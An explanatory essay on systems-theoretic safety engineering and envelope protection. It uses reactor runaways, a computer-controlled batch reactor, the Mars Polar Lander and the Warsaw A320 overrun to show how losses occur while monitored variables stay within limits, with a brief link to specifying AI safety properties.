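# Accidents in which no monitored variable left its limits: systems-theoretic safety engineering and the specification of AI safety properties

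## How limits on measured variables protect a plant, and how systems-theoretic safety sees accidents

Envelope protection is a way of keeping a plant, an aircraft or a machine out of danger. Designers choose a few quantities to monitor, such as temperature, pressure or speed, and the system acts automatically when one of them reaches a limit. Systems-theoretic safety engineering is a newer school of thought about accidents, whose leading figure is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its adherents study how people, machines and organisations affect one another, and pay particular attention to accidents in which every part worked as intended.

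### A heated vessel and its limits

In an invented example, a chemical firm heats a liquid with steam in a closed steel vessel. The product forms at about 150 °C. Above 200 °C the liquid decomposes and gives off gas faster than the relief valve can vent it, so the vessel may burst. A thermometer in the liquid makes temperature a monitored variable, meaning a quantity that instruments measure during operation and compare with a limit. The firm sets safe operating limits, which define the range the variable must stay within, and puts the upper limit at 180 °C.

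The limit is set 20 degrees below the danger value because the vessel responds slowly. After the steam valve shuts, steam left in the jacket around the vessel keeps heating the liquid for a while. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), accordingly defines safe operating limits by combining the design limits of the equipment with the dynamics of the process. In the United States, *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, available in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires employers who handle dangerous chemicals in quantity to record safe limits for such things as temperatures, pressures and flows, and to evaluate what happens outside them.

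Several devices help keep the liquid from reaching 200 °C. An ordinary temperature controller opens and closes the steam valve to hold the liquid near 150 °C. At 165 °C an alarm alerts the operator, who can cut the steam by hand. At 180 °C a trip closes a second steam valve. A trip is an automatic shutdown or other protective action that starts when a variable crosses its limit. An interlock instead blocks an action unless stated conditions hold. In this vessel it might keep the steam off unless the stirrer is turning, because unstirred liquid overheats next to the hot wall.

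Interlocks reset themselves by nature, but Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises that trips should not do so without good justification. Before the steam comes back on after a trip, somebody should find out why the temperature rose. HSE also advises that protective systems be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, so the vessel needs a second thermometer as well as a second valve.

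The alarm is the weakest of these layers because it depends on a person. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the operator as one element of the protective function, along with the sensor, the annunciator and the valve or switch the operator works. HSE assumes that operators of a well-designed system fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable where designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

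Limits work only if instruments can measure a quantity that tracks the danger. The control room has no direct reading of decomposition, so operators monitor temperature instead. Someone must also know the value at which that quantity becomes dangerous, from tests on the liquid or from the strength of the steel, and this value is often uncertain. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, note that there may be considerable uncertainty about the conditions at which the harmful event occurs, and use the equipment's design limit in place of the danger value.

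Then there is time. Akintoye and Harrow estimate how much of it a protective layer has with a simple formula:

time available = (danger value − set point) ÷ rate of change

If the steam valve sticks open and the liquid warms by 1 °C a minute, the operator has 35 minutes from the alarm at 165 °C, and the trip has 20 minutes from 180 °C. If a reaction starts and the liquid warms by 5 °C a minute, the operator has 7 minutes and the trip has 4. The industry guideline that Akintoye and Harrow cite recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it.

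Real plants often allow less time. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a column that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons. In one run they shut off the refrigerant to a condenser, and the gas leaving a compressor warmed from its normal 62 °C past a set point of 80 °C towards the compressor's maximum of 120 °C. In all three runs the available time fell well below the recommended minimum, so an alarm could not count as a protective layer and automatic devices had to protect the plant. American law applies the same reasoning to nuclear reactors. The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires a reactor's trip settings to leave enough room for automatic action to correct the situation before the variable passes its safety limit.

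### Reliability and safety

Envelope protection fits most naturally with an older view of accidents, in which they happen because something breaks. For example, a valve sticks, the temperature rises out of control, and the automatic trip may or may not shut the plant down in time. Engineers who hold this view concentrate on making parts reliable and providing backups for when they fail. Leveson first objects to the inference that a system made of reliable parts must be safe.

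*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. In this usage, a component fails when it stops doing what it was specified to do. The book defines safety separately, as the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

A warehouse door that has closed at ten every night for ten years, as its specification requires, is reliable. It is also unsafe if the specification makes no provision for a person standing in the doorway. A lift that stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors whenever a sensor gives a doubtful reading is safe but unreliable, because it may abandon one journey in twenty.

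A fuller specification would have made the door's behaviour a failure, but somebody has to think of that specification first, and counting failures against the old one won't reveal what it should include. More reliability doesn't always make a system safer either. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

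An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by opening and closing it ten thousand times on a bench, but no such test exists for its safety. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, a paper from the early 2000s, Leveson argues that statements about a valve's safety are meaningless without reference to the plant around it, since a component that is perfectly safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Systems theorists call such properties emergent because they arise from the way the parts interact and can't be found by examining each part alone.

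### Losses, hazards and safety constraints

In systems-theoretic safety, a loss is any outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable. Death and injury count, and so may a wrecked machine, a failed space mission or the loss of a large sum of money. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For the heated vessel, a release of hot vapour is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind, sparks and who is standing nearby, none of which the vessel's designers control. They do have some control over whether the vapour gets out, so the hazard is defined as the release.

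A safety constraint states what a system must always or never do to avoid its hazards. The simplest kind is an upper limit on a variable. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), gives the example of a reactor whose pressure must never exceed a particular value.

Other constraints cannot be written as a limit on a single measured variable. In one example from Leveson's earlier paper, the power must never be on while the access door to a high-voltage source is open. A live circuit and an open door are each normal, and only the combination is dangerous, so a limit on either variable alone cannot express the rule. Another constraint is that pilots in a combat zone must always be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones, which no gauge measures. Constraints can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must not open unless the train is stopped at a platform,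 yet they must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. Designers have to resolve such conflicts before they can write down anything checkable.

### The control loop

Leveson uses the feedback loop of control engineering to describe how constraints are enforced. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process. Feedback from the process updates the controller's process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process. The controller bases its next control action on that model.

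For the steam-heated vessel, the controller is the program that works the steam valve, and its control action is opening or closing the valve. The controlled process is the liquid in the vessel, and the thermometer supplies the feedback. The program's process model may be just two numbers, the latest temperature and the target, as in a household thermostat. An operator's process model, usually called a mental model, is far richer and includes what is in the vessel that day, whether the stirrer is running, and which alarms tend to go off for no reason.

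A controller that is working correctly can still do harm when its process model doesn't match the process. Suppose the thermometer sits near the top of the vessel and a hot layer forms at the bottom. The thermometer correctly reads 150 °C, but the process model applies that temperature to the whole vessel, so the program keeps the steam on, as its rules require. According to Leveson, a mismatch can also arise because the model was wrong from the start, through poor training or a software flaw, or because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. The controller may then give a dangerous command, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong moment, or act for too long or too short a time.

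A trip is a small control loop, of a type Leveson calls an active control. It must detect a dangerous condition, measure some variable, interpret the measurement and respond, all before the loss occurs. Passive controls protect by their presence alone. For example, if an engineer runs the circuit of a high-power outlet through the door that shields it, opening the door breaks the circuit without any measurement or decision. The active version needs a sensor on the door and a controller that cuts the power, so it can fail in more ways. Engineers often choose active controls anyway, for good reasons such as flexibility, lower weight and the ability to work over long distances.

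Control loops also form a hierarchy. Operators control the plant, managers control the operators' procedures and training, and regulators set conditions for the firm. Each level relies on feedback from the level below, so the manager of an oil refinery also needs a process model that covers the condition of the safety equipment, the training of the workforce and how far people follow the safety rules.

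### STAMP and where it came from

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes losses to controls that did not enforce a system's safety constraints. An investigator who uses STAMP asks which constraints the system violated and why the controls did not prevent this. Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, whereas traditional analysts use the probability of failures and the severity of their results.

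On its own, the claim is hard to refute, because after almost any accident one can name a constraint that somebody should have enforced. Leveson presents STAMP as a theoretical model of causation on which others can build tools. STAMP's value therefore depends on whether engineers who use those tools, such as the hazard analysis method STPA, find in advance dangers they would otherwise have missed.

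Leveson developed the model out of frustration. She had worked on software safety since the first week of an academic job, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called about a problem on a torpedo project. By around 2000, according to the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, progress seemed to have stalled. Engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that had little apparent effect on accidents. Standard techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures, had changed very little while computers were being added to nearly every system.

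Leveson set out STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in *Safety Science* in 2004. The book followed in 2012, with a further edition in 2016. Much of the material was older. Leveson drew on the systems theory of the 1930s and 1940s, on the "System Safety" that American aerospace engineers developed for military aircraft and missiles in the 1950s, and on Jens Rasmussen's description of how organisations under cost pressure migrate towards the edge of safe behaviour.

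STAMP includes the older view that component failures cause accidents. Leveson wrote in 2026 that they still do and that engineers must still control them. If a valve sticks, the investigator treats that as part of the explanation, then asks why it stuck and why nothing around it prevented the harm. The answer may be poor maintenance or a design without enough margin. STAMP also covers accidents that arise from interactions among parts that all meet their specifications. Leveson argues, largely from well-known disasters, that such accidents are growing in number and importance. Those disasters show that accidents of this kind happen, but not how common they are.

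The difference matters in practice for envelope protection. If a stuck steam valve drives the temperature past 180 °C, the trip acts. But an unsafe interaction among working parts may not move any reading towards its limit, or may do so only when too little time remains to act. A loss can therefore occur while every monitored variable is within its limits. This matters to anyone who writes safety rules for a machine to check, including proponents of guaranteed safe AI, who want a verifier to show that an AI system meets a mathematical safety specification.

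## The condition under which limits prevent accidents, and the ways it can fail

Envelope protection can fail to prevent an accident because the readings never leave their limits, or because they leave them too late for the protective action to help. A single condition, stated in set notation, rules out both failures.

### The containment condition

In control theory, the state of a plant is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next. For a steam-heated vessel, this includes the temperature at every point in the liquid, the liquid's composition, whether the stirrer is turning and how far each valve is open. Instruments measure only a few of these quantities, so many different states give the same readings.

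Let S be the set of all states in which every reading lies within its limits. Let R be the set of states from which the protective action, started at once and with all its delays, still prevents the loss. To fix R, the designers must also list the disturbances they want the plant to survive, such as a loss of cooling or a stuck valve. The action has to work against every disturbance on the list. Limits protect the plant if

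S ⊆ R

For limits to prevent accidents, the protective action must still be able to save the plant whenever its state looks acceptable on the instruments.

Suppose the condition holds and the plant starts in S. While it stays in S it is also in R, which contains no state in which the loss has already happened, so no loss has occurred. If the plant leaves S, some monitored variable leaves its safe operating limits, and this threshold crossing starts the action. The plant was in R up to that moment, so the action succeeds by the definition of R.

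If the condition fails, the plant can reach a state x that lies in S but not in R. In that state, the readings give nobody a reason to act, but at least one disturbance on the list would defeat the protective action even if the action started immediately. If starting later works no better than starting earlier, the same disturbance would also defeat an action that starts when a reading crosses a limit, if that ever happens.

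The accidents at issue start from such a state, written x ∈ S \ R. A plant can pass through many of these states unharmed, because the disturbance may not occur. States that the plant cannot physically reach don't matter. Engineers can close the gap between S and R by tightening limits or monitoring more quantities, which shrinks S, or by making the protective action faster or stronger, which enlarges R. They can also design the plant so that it never enters the gap.

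The Code of Federal Regulations comes close to stating the condition for nuclear reactors. Its rule on trip settings amounts to containment, one variable at a time, for variables that already have a safety limit. The regulation also requires operators to maintain the conditions that the plant's accident analysis starts from. If the plant no longer meets one of them, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a permitted remedy. R was calculated assuming these conditions hold, and it may be smaller when they don't.

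Control theorists use a close relative of R. Du, Venkidasalapathy and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control for Safety-Critical Chemical Reactors*, work with a "dynamic safe set". A starting state x(0) belongs to this set if

y(t) ∈ Y for all times t ≥ 0 and all disturbances w(t) ∈ W

where y(t) is the plant's output, Y is the range that the safety constraints allow, and W is a bounded set of disturbances. Meeting the constraints now does not guarantee meeting them later, because the momentum of the process may carry it past them. If the controller in this definition is the protective action, delays included, the dynamic safe set is a cautious version of R.

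The safe set also depends on which equipment is working. Du and colleagues simulated a reactor in which hydrogen peroxide oxidises 3-picoline, a reaction that releases a great deal of heat. When they cut off the coolant completely, the safe set of the ordinary temperature controller became empty, so no starting state was safe. Switching to a backup controller that reduced the feed gave a safe set that covered only a small part of the original.

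### A reactor with one temperature and two levels of danger

Chemical firms often run a heat-releasing reaction by feeding one ingredient gradually into another while a cooling system holds the temperature steady. If each portion reacts as soon as it enters, stopping the feed also stops the heat. But if the ingredient arrives faster than it reacts, unreacted material builds up, and if the cooling then fails, this material keeps reacting and heating the mixture even after the feed has stopped.

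The temperature that the mixture would reach is

T = T_process + X × ΔT_ad

Here X is the unreacted fraction, the share of the reaction that can still take place. ΔT_ad is the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the complete reaction would heat the mixture if no heat escaped. Masaryk University's *Thermal Safety* (2020), a lecture for students, gives the formula in this form and calls the result the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR. Strictly, the MTSR is the highest value of T during a batch. Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors*, credit the concept to a 1988 paper by Gygax.

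The formula relies on simplifying assumptions. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, the MTSR counts only the heat of the intended reaction and assumes that the feed stops immediately. The temperature would rise above the calculated value if the feed valve closed late or if a second reaction started at the higher temperature.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the process runs at 60 °C with an adiabatic rise of 150 K. If cooling fails with 10% unreacted, the mixture reaches 60 + 0.10 × 150 = 75 °C. With 40% unreacted, it reaches 60 + 0.40 × 150 = 120 °C. While the cooling works, the thermometer reads 60 °C in both cases. A rise of 150 K is realistic. *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* reports about 82 K for one industrial nitration and 197 K for its quenching step.

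Suppose also that the mixture starts to decompose dangerously at 110 °C, and that a trip at 80 °C stops the feed. Then S contains every state with T_process ≤ 80 °C. R contains only the states from which the mixture stays at or below 110 °C without cooling, which means T_process + 150X ≤ 110. A reactor at 60 °C with 40% unreacted is in S but not in R.

If the cooling fails in that state, the temperature climbs to 80 °C and the trip stops the feed as designed. Heating the mixture by 20 K has used up about 13 of the 40 percentage points. The remaining 27 heat it by another 40 K, to 120 °C.

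The plant needs a limit on the unreacted fraction, because a lower trip setting would not solve the problem. The trip would have to act at 50 °C, below the temperature at which the process runs, to protect a reactor with 40% unreacted, and at −40 °C to protect one in which nothing had reacted yet.

Running the process cooler can increase the danger, because a cooler mixture reacts more slowly and more unreacted feed accumulates. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* describes highly exothermic or slow reactions whose MTSR has a minimum at a particular process temperature. Just below that temperature, cooling the process further raises the temperature the reactor would reach after a cooling failure.

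The gap can be large in practical designs too. In *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints*, Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated the feed schedule that would make the most product in the time available, with the reactor held at 350 K (77 °C) throughout. Under that schedule, the temperature the reactor would reach if cooling failed rose to its permitted maximum of 397 K (124 °C) and stayed there for part of the batch, but a chart of the reactor's actual temperature would not have shown the rise.

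### How acceptable readings come to include dangerous states

S can extend beyond R most simply when nobody measures the decisive quantity, as with the unreacted fraction. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, list four conditions for controlling a safety constraint. The controller must have the constraint as a goal, be able to affect the system, have a model of the process and be able to determine the system's state. A temperature trip on the gradually fed reactor fails the last condition because it does not measure the unreacted fraction.

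Sometimes the missing quantity can be worked out from others. Control theorists call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over a period are enough to determine its state. Engineers cannot distinguish 10% unreacted from 40% with the thermometer alone, but they can with a record of how much material went in and how much heat came out. Other differences cannot be worked out from the measurements. The reactor that Du and colleagues modelled has three sensors, so engineers can separate at most three faults and disturbances from one another. Coolant that is too warm weakens the cooling in the same way as coolant that flows too slowly, so engineers cannot use the method to tell which has occurred.

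A combination of values can also be dangerous even when each value is acceptable alone. Separate limits on two variables define a rectangle of permitted states, and the boundary of R may cut off one of its corners. In the example, limits of 80 °C on temperature and 20% on the unreacted fraction would achieve containment, since 80 + 0.20 × 150 = 110. They would also forbid harmless states, such as 60 °C with 30% unreacted, which leads only to 105 °C. A limit on the sum T_process + 150X permits these states and still excludes the dangerous ones.

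Nuclear engineers already write joint limits on several variables. Salem Study System's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, an unofficial study copy of a plant's specifications, includes one on thermal power, pressure and coolant temperature. Combinations that span several pieces of equipment are harder to monitor. Leveson and Stephanopoulos regard traditional operating envelopes as safety constraints that cover only a single unit or a small cluster of units. Few plants have computers that check whether the material and energy entering a whole section match what leaves it. Operators usually watch the trends and work out the balance in their heads.

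The same reading can mean different things in different operating modes or at different points in a sequence. When Du and colleagues simulated the start-up of their reactor, its temperature fell for the first 12 minutes while the reactants accumulated, before the reaction took hold. A low temperature may be reassuring in normal running, but during those minutes the amount of heat the reactants could release was growing.

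Order and timing matter in the same way. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the expert commission for safety in the Swiss chemical industry, describes a runaway in a process where operators were supposed to add acrylic acid and a persulfate solution together over two hours. When the accident happened, the vessel had received 80% of the acid mixture but only 10% of the persulfate. Adding a little more persulfate then started a rapid polymerisation. A normal batch also reaches each of these amounts, but at different times.

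R can also shrink after the designers have set the limits. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. The change may be gradual. For example, scale and algae can build up in a cooling circuit and slow the removal of heat, while the limits remain those written for the clean circuit.

ESCIS also describes an accident caused by several small changes in combination. A plant fitted a different agitator to make room for a cooling coil, and later removed the coil. Six months after that, someone accidentally moved the agitator to its highest position, so it no longer reached the liquid at the start of a batch. The ingredients settled in layers, and a sensor in the cold lower layer correctly showed a low temperature, so the control system applied full steam heating. When the rising liquid reached the agitator, the layers mixed, and the reaction ran away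 and ruptured the vessel's cover. ESCIS judged that risk analysis could hardly have predicted this sequence, which is a reason to expect less from any method for finding such accidents in advance.

Finally, the designers may have misunderstood the danger from the start. Engineers have only an estimate of R, and S may fit inside the estimate without fitting inside R. ESCIS warns against one such mistake, which is to keep a chemical reactor a fixed distance below the temperature at which a substance begins to release heat. That method is reasonable for drying or milling, but a reactor has to release heat to do its job, and a fixed margin does not account for how far the temperature could climb after a malfunction.

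The size of the heat release can also mislead. *Synthesis of 4-chloro-3-nitrobenzotrifluoride*, a safety study of one such process, notes that a less exothermic mixture that decomposes at a low temperature can be much more dangerous than a more exothermic one. Leveson finds a similar pattern in software, where most losses come from requirements that rest on wrong or incomplete assumptions about how the system operates, or that leave some of its states unhandled.

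### No crossing, late crossing and misleading crossing

In the clearest cases, every reading stays within its limits until the loss has happened. The live high-voltage circuit behind an open door is an example if the instruments monitor only the voltage. The voltage is normal before, during and after somebody touches the conductor.

A crossing is late if it comes when protective action can no longer prevent the loss. The reactor with 40% unreacted is an example, since its temperature does pass 80 °C on its way to 120 °C. Runaway reactions are prone to late crossings because their heating accelerates. MAHB's *Chemical Accident Prevention & Preparedness*, a bulletin from the European Commission's accident-hazards bureau, explains that heat production can grow exponentially with temperature while cooling capacity grows only linearly. ESCIS gives the usual rule that a reaction runs two to three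 times faster for every 10 K of warming. The temperature therefore rises slowly at first, when there is plenty of time to act, and quickly at the end.

Whether a limit crossing comes too late to prevent an accident depends on the action that follows. In the simulations by Du and colleagues, the reactor normally ran at about 350 K and had to stay below 375 K. After a complete loss of coolant, cutting the feed worked if the backup controller took over within 10 minutes, but not if it took over after 20. Injecting 5 millilitres of cold solvent still worked at 20 minutes, but injecting 3 millilitres did not. The team's estimator, which inferred from the readings how much coolant flow had been lost, needed up to 30 minutes to reach the right value in tests with partial losses, so they designed the protection to act before the estimate was complete.

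In other cases a reading crosses a limit early enough but does not lead to the right response, because the crossing is unrelated to the danger or because people misread it. Suppose the gradually fed reactor also has an alarm for low coolant flow. When the feed stops reacting properly, less heat comes off and the temperature controller closes the coolant valve. The alarm sounds, and the operator concludes that the reaction is nearly finished, although unreacted material is building up. Containment depends on a crossing triggering the action used to define R, but this alarm did not lead the operator to stop the feed, even though there was still time.

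Only accidents in which no limit was crossed fully fit the claim that no monitored variable left its limits. A late crossing raises the question of where the limit was set and how fast the protection acted. A misread crossing is mainly a problem of displays, training or the logic of the response. Counting all three together would exaggerate how often accidents happen while every monitored variable stays within its limits.

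### The objection that some threshold is always crossed

A sceptic may reply that every accident crosses some threshold, and that the engineers in these cases merely monitored the wrong variable. The sceptic is right mathematically, because given the complete state of a plant, one can always define a quantity that changes sign when the state leaves R. Even the open door and live circuit cross a threshold on a variable that is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Where the order of events matters, the state can include a record of them.

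Du and colleagues use a quantity of this kind, the "dynamic safety margin", which is the distance from the plant's current state to the boundary of the dynamic safe set. In simulations where the reactor lost half its maximum coolant flow, switching to the backup controller at a margin of 0.2 or 0.1 kept it safe, but waiting until the margin reached zero led to runaway. So even a threshold on what looks like the right variable needs room for delay and error.

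Systems-theoretic safety engineering also uses thresholds, since its constraints include limits such as Leveson's on reactor pressure. The defensible claim is therefore that in some accidents, no variable that people knew to monitor left its limits in time to prevent the accident. It would be false to claim that no variable of any kind crossed a threshold.

Once engineers have identified the hidden variable, they can often set a limit on it. Ubrich and colleagues did this for an ester-forming reaction run at 70 °C in a laboratory calorimeter, a small reactor built to measure heat. Every eight seconds, a computer used the temperatures of the reactor and its jacket to estimate the heat released so far. By comparing this with the amount of material fed, it calculated the unreacted fraction and the temperature that a cooling failure would produce. The pump ran at full rate while that temperature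 was below the limit minus a safety allowance, and stopped when it was above that threshold. With the same safety limit, this method converted 20% more of the material than the constant feed rate that industry commonly uses.

Such a variable is less certain than a thermometer reading. Ubrich and colleagues expect errors of about 10% in industrial plants. If that error applied to the heat released, then in the illustrative reactor, fully fed and with 10% unreacted, the computer could estimate the unreacted share at anywhere from 1% to 19%. The predicted temperature would lie between 61.5 and 88.5 °C. With 40% unreacted, it would lie between 111 and 129 °C, still above the danger value of 110 °C. Even with this error, the estimate can distinguish the two states, which the thermometer cannot do.

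The objection is stronger when it concerns who deserves credit for identifying the missing variable. Gygax published the MTSR concept in 1988, and ESCIS warned in 1993 that engineers often gave too little thought to how far temperatures could climb after a malfunction. Both contributions came from specialists who understood the chemistry, well before STAMP. Systems-theoretic methods are worth using if they lead a team to the missing variable in a plant for which no specialist has yet written the formula. An investigator judging whether they would have done so in a past accident has to start from what people monitored and knew at the time, because the right variable is easy to name afterwards.

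## Software that did what it was specified to do

Software can cause a loss without failing. This can happen when its requirements, the written statements of what the program must do with its inputs, don't cover some state of the plant or are wrong for that state.

Software does not wear out as a valve does. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes it as pure design, so every error in it is a design error. Testing and backup computers, two common defences against component failure, are therefore much less effective against software errors. Testers usually check a program against its requirements, so a program that follows a wrong requirement passes. A backup computer helps when the main one breaks, but if both run the same program, they make the same mistake. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers encountered the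 same unexpected value, and both shut themselves down as their designers had intended.

### A batch reactor that held its cooling water steady

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who wrote widely about industrial accidents, described one at a computer-controlled reactor. The computer regulated the flow of catalyst, which starts the reaction, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that carried away the heat. It also received fault signals from other parts of the plant. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything it controlled as it was.

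One day a signal indicated that the oil in a gearbox was low. The computer sounded the alarm and held its outputs steady. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The operators checked the gearbox and found the oil level normal, but by then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had opened and the contents had escaped into the air.

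Holding everything steady is a reasonable response to a minor fault in a plant that is running steadily. It gives the operators time to investigate and stops the computer from making large changes based on doubtful information. But it assumes that the present settings will stay safe throughout the investigation.

Some made-up figures show how quickly that assumption can fail. If the reaction gives off 300 kW and the water carries away 100 kW, the remaining 200 kW heats the batch. If the batch needs 10,000 kJ to warm by 1 °C, it will warm by 1.2 °C a minute, or 30 °C in 25 minutes, and faster as the reaction speeds up. If the alarm had sounded an hour earlier, before the catalyst went in, the same rule would have done no harm because there would have been no reaction heat to remove.

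In this accident, an oil reading crossed its limit early, but it had nothing to do with the reaction. It kept the cooling from being adjusted and drew the operators away. The pressure later crossed a threshold too, opening the relief valve, but the release through that valve was itself the loss. More reliable parts would have helped only by preventing the false oil signal, and a real shortage of oil at the same moment would have had the same result.

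*Chapter 33. Control*, from Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?*, similarly distinguishes what designers ask of instruments from what the designers want. Its example is an alarm that could detect low water pressure, when the designers needed to know whether water was available.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that software probably caused the loss by shutting down the descent engines too early.

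Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over, so the software cut them as soon as any one leg indicated contact. The software sampled each sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two positive readings in a row, so a single stray reading could not stop the engines. The software also could not cut the engines until the radar had measured an altitude of 40 metres.

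The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal. In JPL's tests, these signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on when the signal starts in the sampling cycle. A 16-millisecond signal that starts at a random point has a 60% chance of producing two.

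After two positive readings, the software stored a touchdown for that leg. About a minute later, when the lander reached 40 metres, the software checked whether each sensor was healthy. The false signal had ended, so the sensor correctly indicated no contact and passed the check, but the stored touchdown was still in memory. The three conditions for stopping the engines were now met: a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and would have fallen for a little over two seconds before striking the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 kilometres an hour.

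A sensor permanently stuck in the "contact" position would have done less harm, because the health check would have excluded it and the sensors on the other legs would have detected the real landing. Engineers had tested this case, and the good result gave them some confidence in the software, but they had not tested a sensor that gave a false signal and then recovered.

To guard against false signals, the mission's system requirements stated that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the engineers later changed to 40. The requirement did not mention false signals. When engineers transferred the requirements to the software specification, they left this sentence out. They kept another that told the software to start sampling before the lander entered the atmosphere, so that the load on the processor would stay constant. Engineers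 had learned from trouble on earlier missions to avoid sudden changes in that load.

The programmers therefore had no written requirement to clear the stored touchdown signal at 40 metres, and the testers had no such requirement to test against. Engineers fixed the problem for the lander planned for 2001 by adding one line of code that reset the stored signal.

Leveson uses the lander as an example of software that operates exactly as specified. Whether software has "failed" can depend on which document it is judged against. The lander's program followed the document its programmers worked from, but it broke a system requirement by using data from far above 40 metres.

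People had several chances to find the error. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineers did not consider them when they reviewed the code two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but nobody repeated the unfolding test. The error was discovered only after the spacecraft was lost, during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

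A conventional analysis had identified the danger before the landing, when a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. This is evidence that older methods can find such hazards. JPL recounts that the contractor's description of the software and its testing left the experts with no concerns. They did not trace the stored value through the code from an altitude of 1,500 metres down to 40.

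The board had no data from the descent because the lander was not designed to transmit any. It judged that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists six other plausible explanations, including a landing site that the spacecraft could not survive and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. The best evidence for early shutdown comes from two tests in which engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander in a cold vacuum chamber. Both times, at least one leg produced a signal long enough to stop the engines. Nobody can confirm that the lander was still healthy when it began its final descent, but if it was, early shutdown is very likely.

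If the board is right, the lander crossed no safety limit before its engines stopped. The leg signal did pass a threshold, but that threshold marked a normal event in the landing, not a limit on safe operation. For about a minute, the lander's altitude and speed were normal, although a value stored in the computer's memory would lead to its destruction. Nobody had thought to monitor that value.

Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in 2016 after a related error. Its motion sensor reached the top of its range, and the computer calculated that the lander was below the surface. The computer then released the parachute and switched off the thrusters at an altitude of 3.7 kilometres.

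### The Airbus overrun at Warsaw

Software on an Airbus A320 also had to determine whether the vehicle was on the ground, and it made the opposite error. On 14 September 1993, the plane, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 slows down on the runway in three ways. Ground spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy the lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and there are ordinary wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so interlocks kept them shut until certain readings indicated that it had landed:

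- The spoilers needed either weight on both main landing gears, enough to compress their shock absorbers, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
- The reversers needed weight on both main landing gears.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed the wheels on both sides to be turning fast enough.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of about 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override the interlocks on the spoilers and reversers.

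The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. But by the time they landed, they had a tailwind of about 18 knots. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left gear registered contact nine seconds and 755 metres later.

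The spoilers and reversers started to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The tyres slid on a layer of water. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end.

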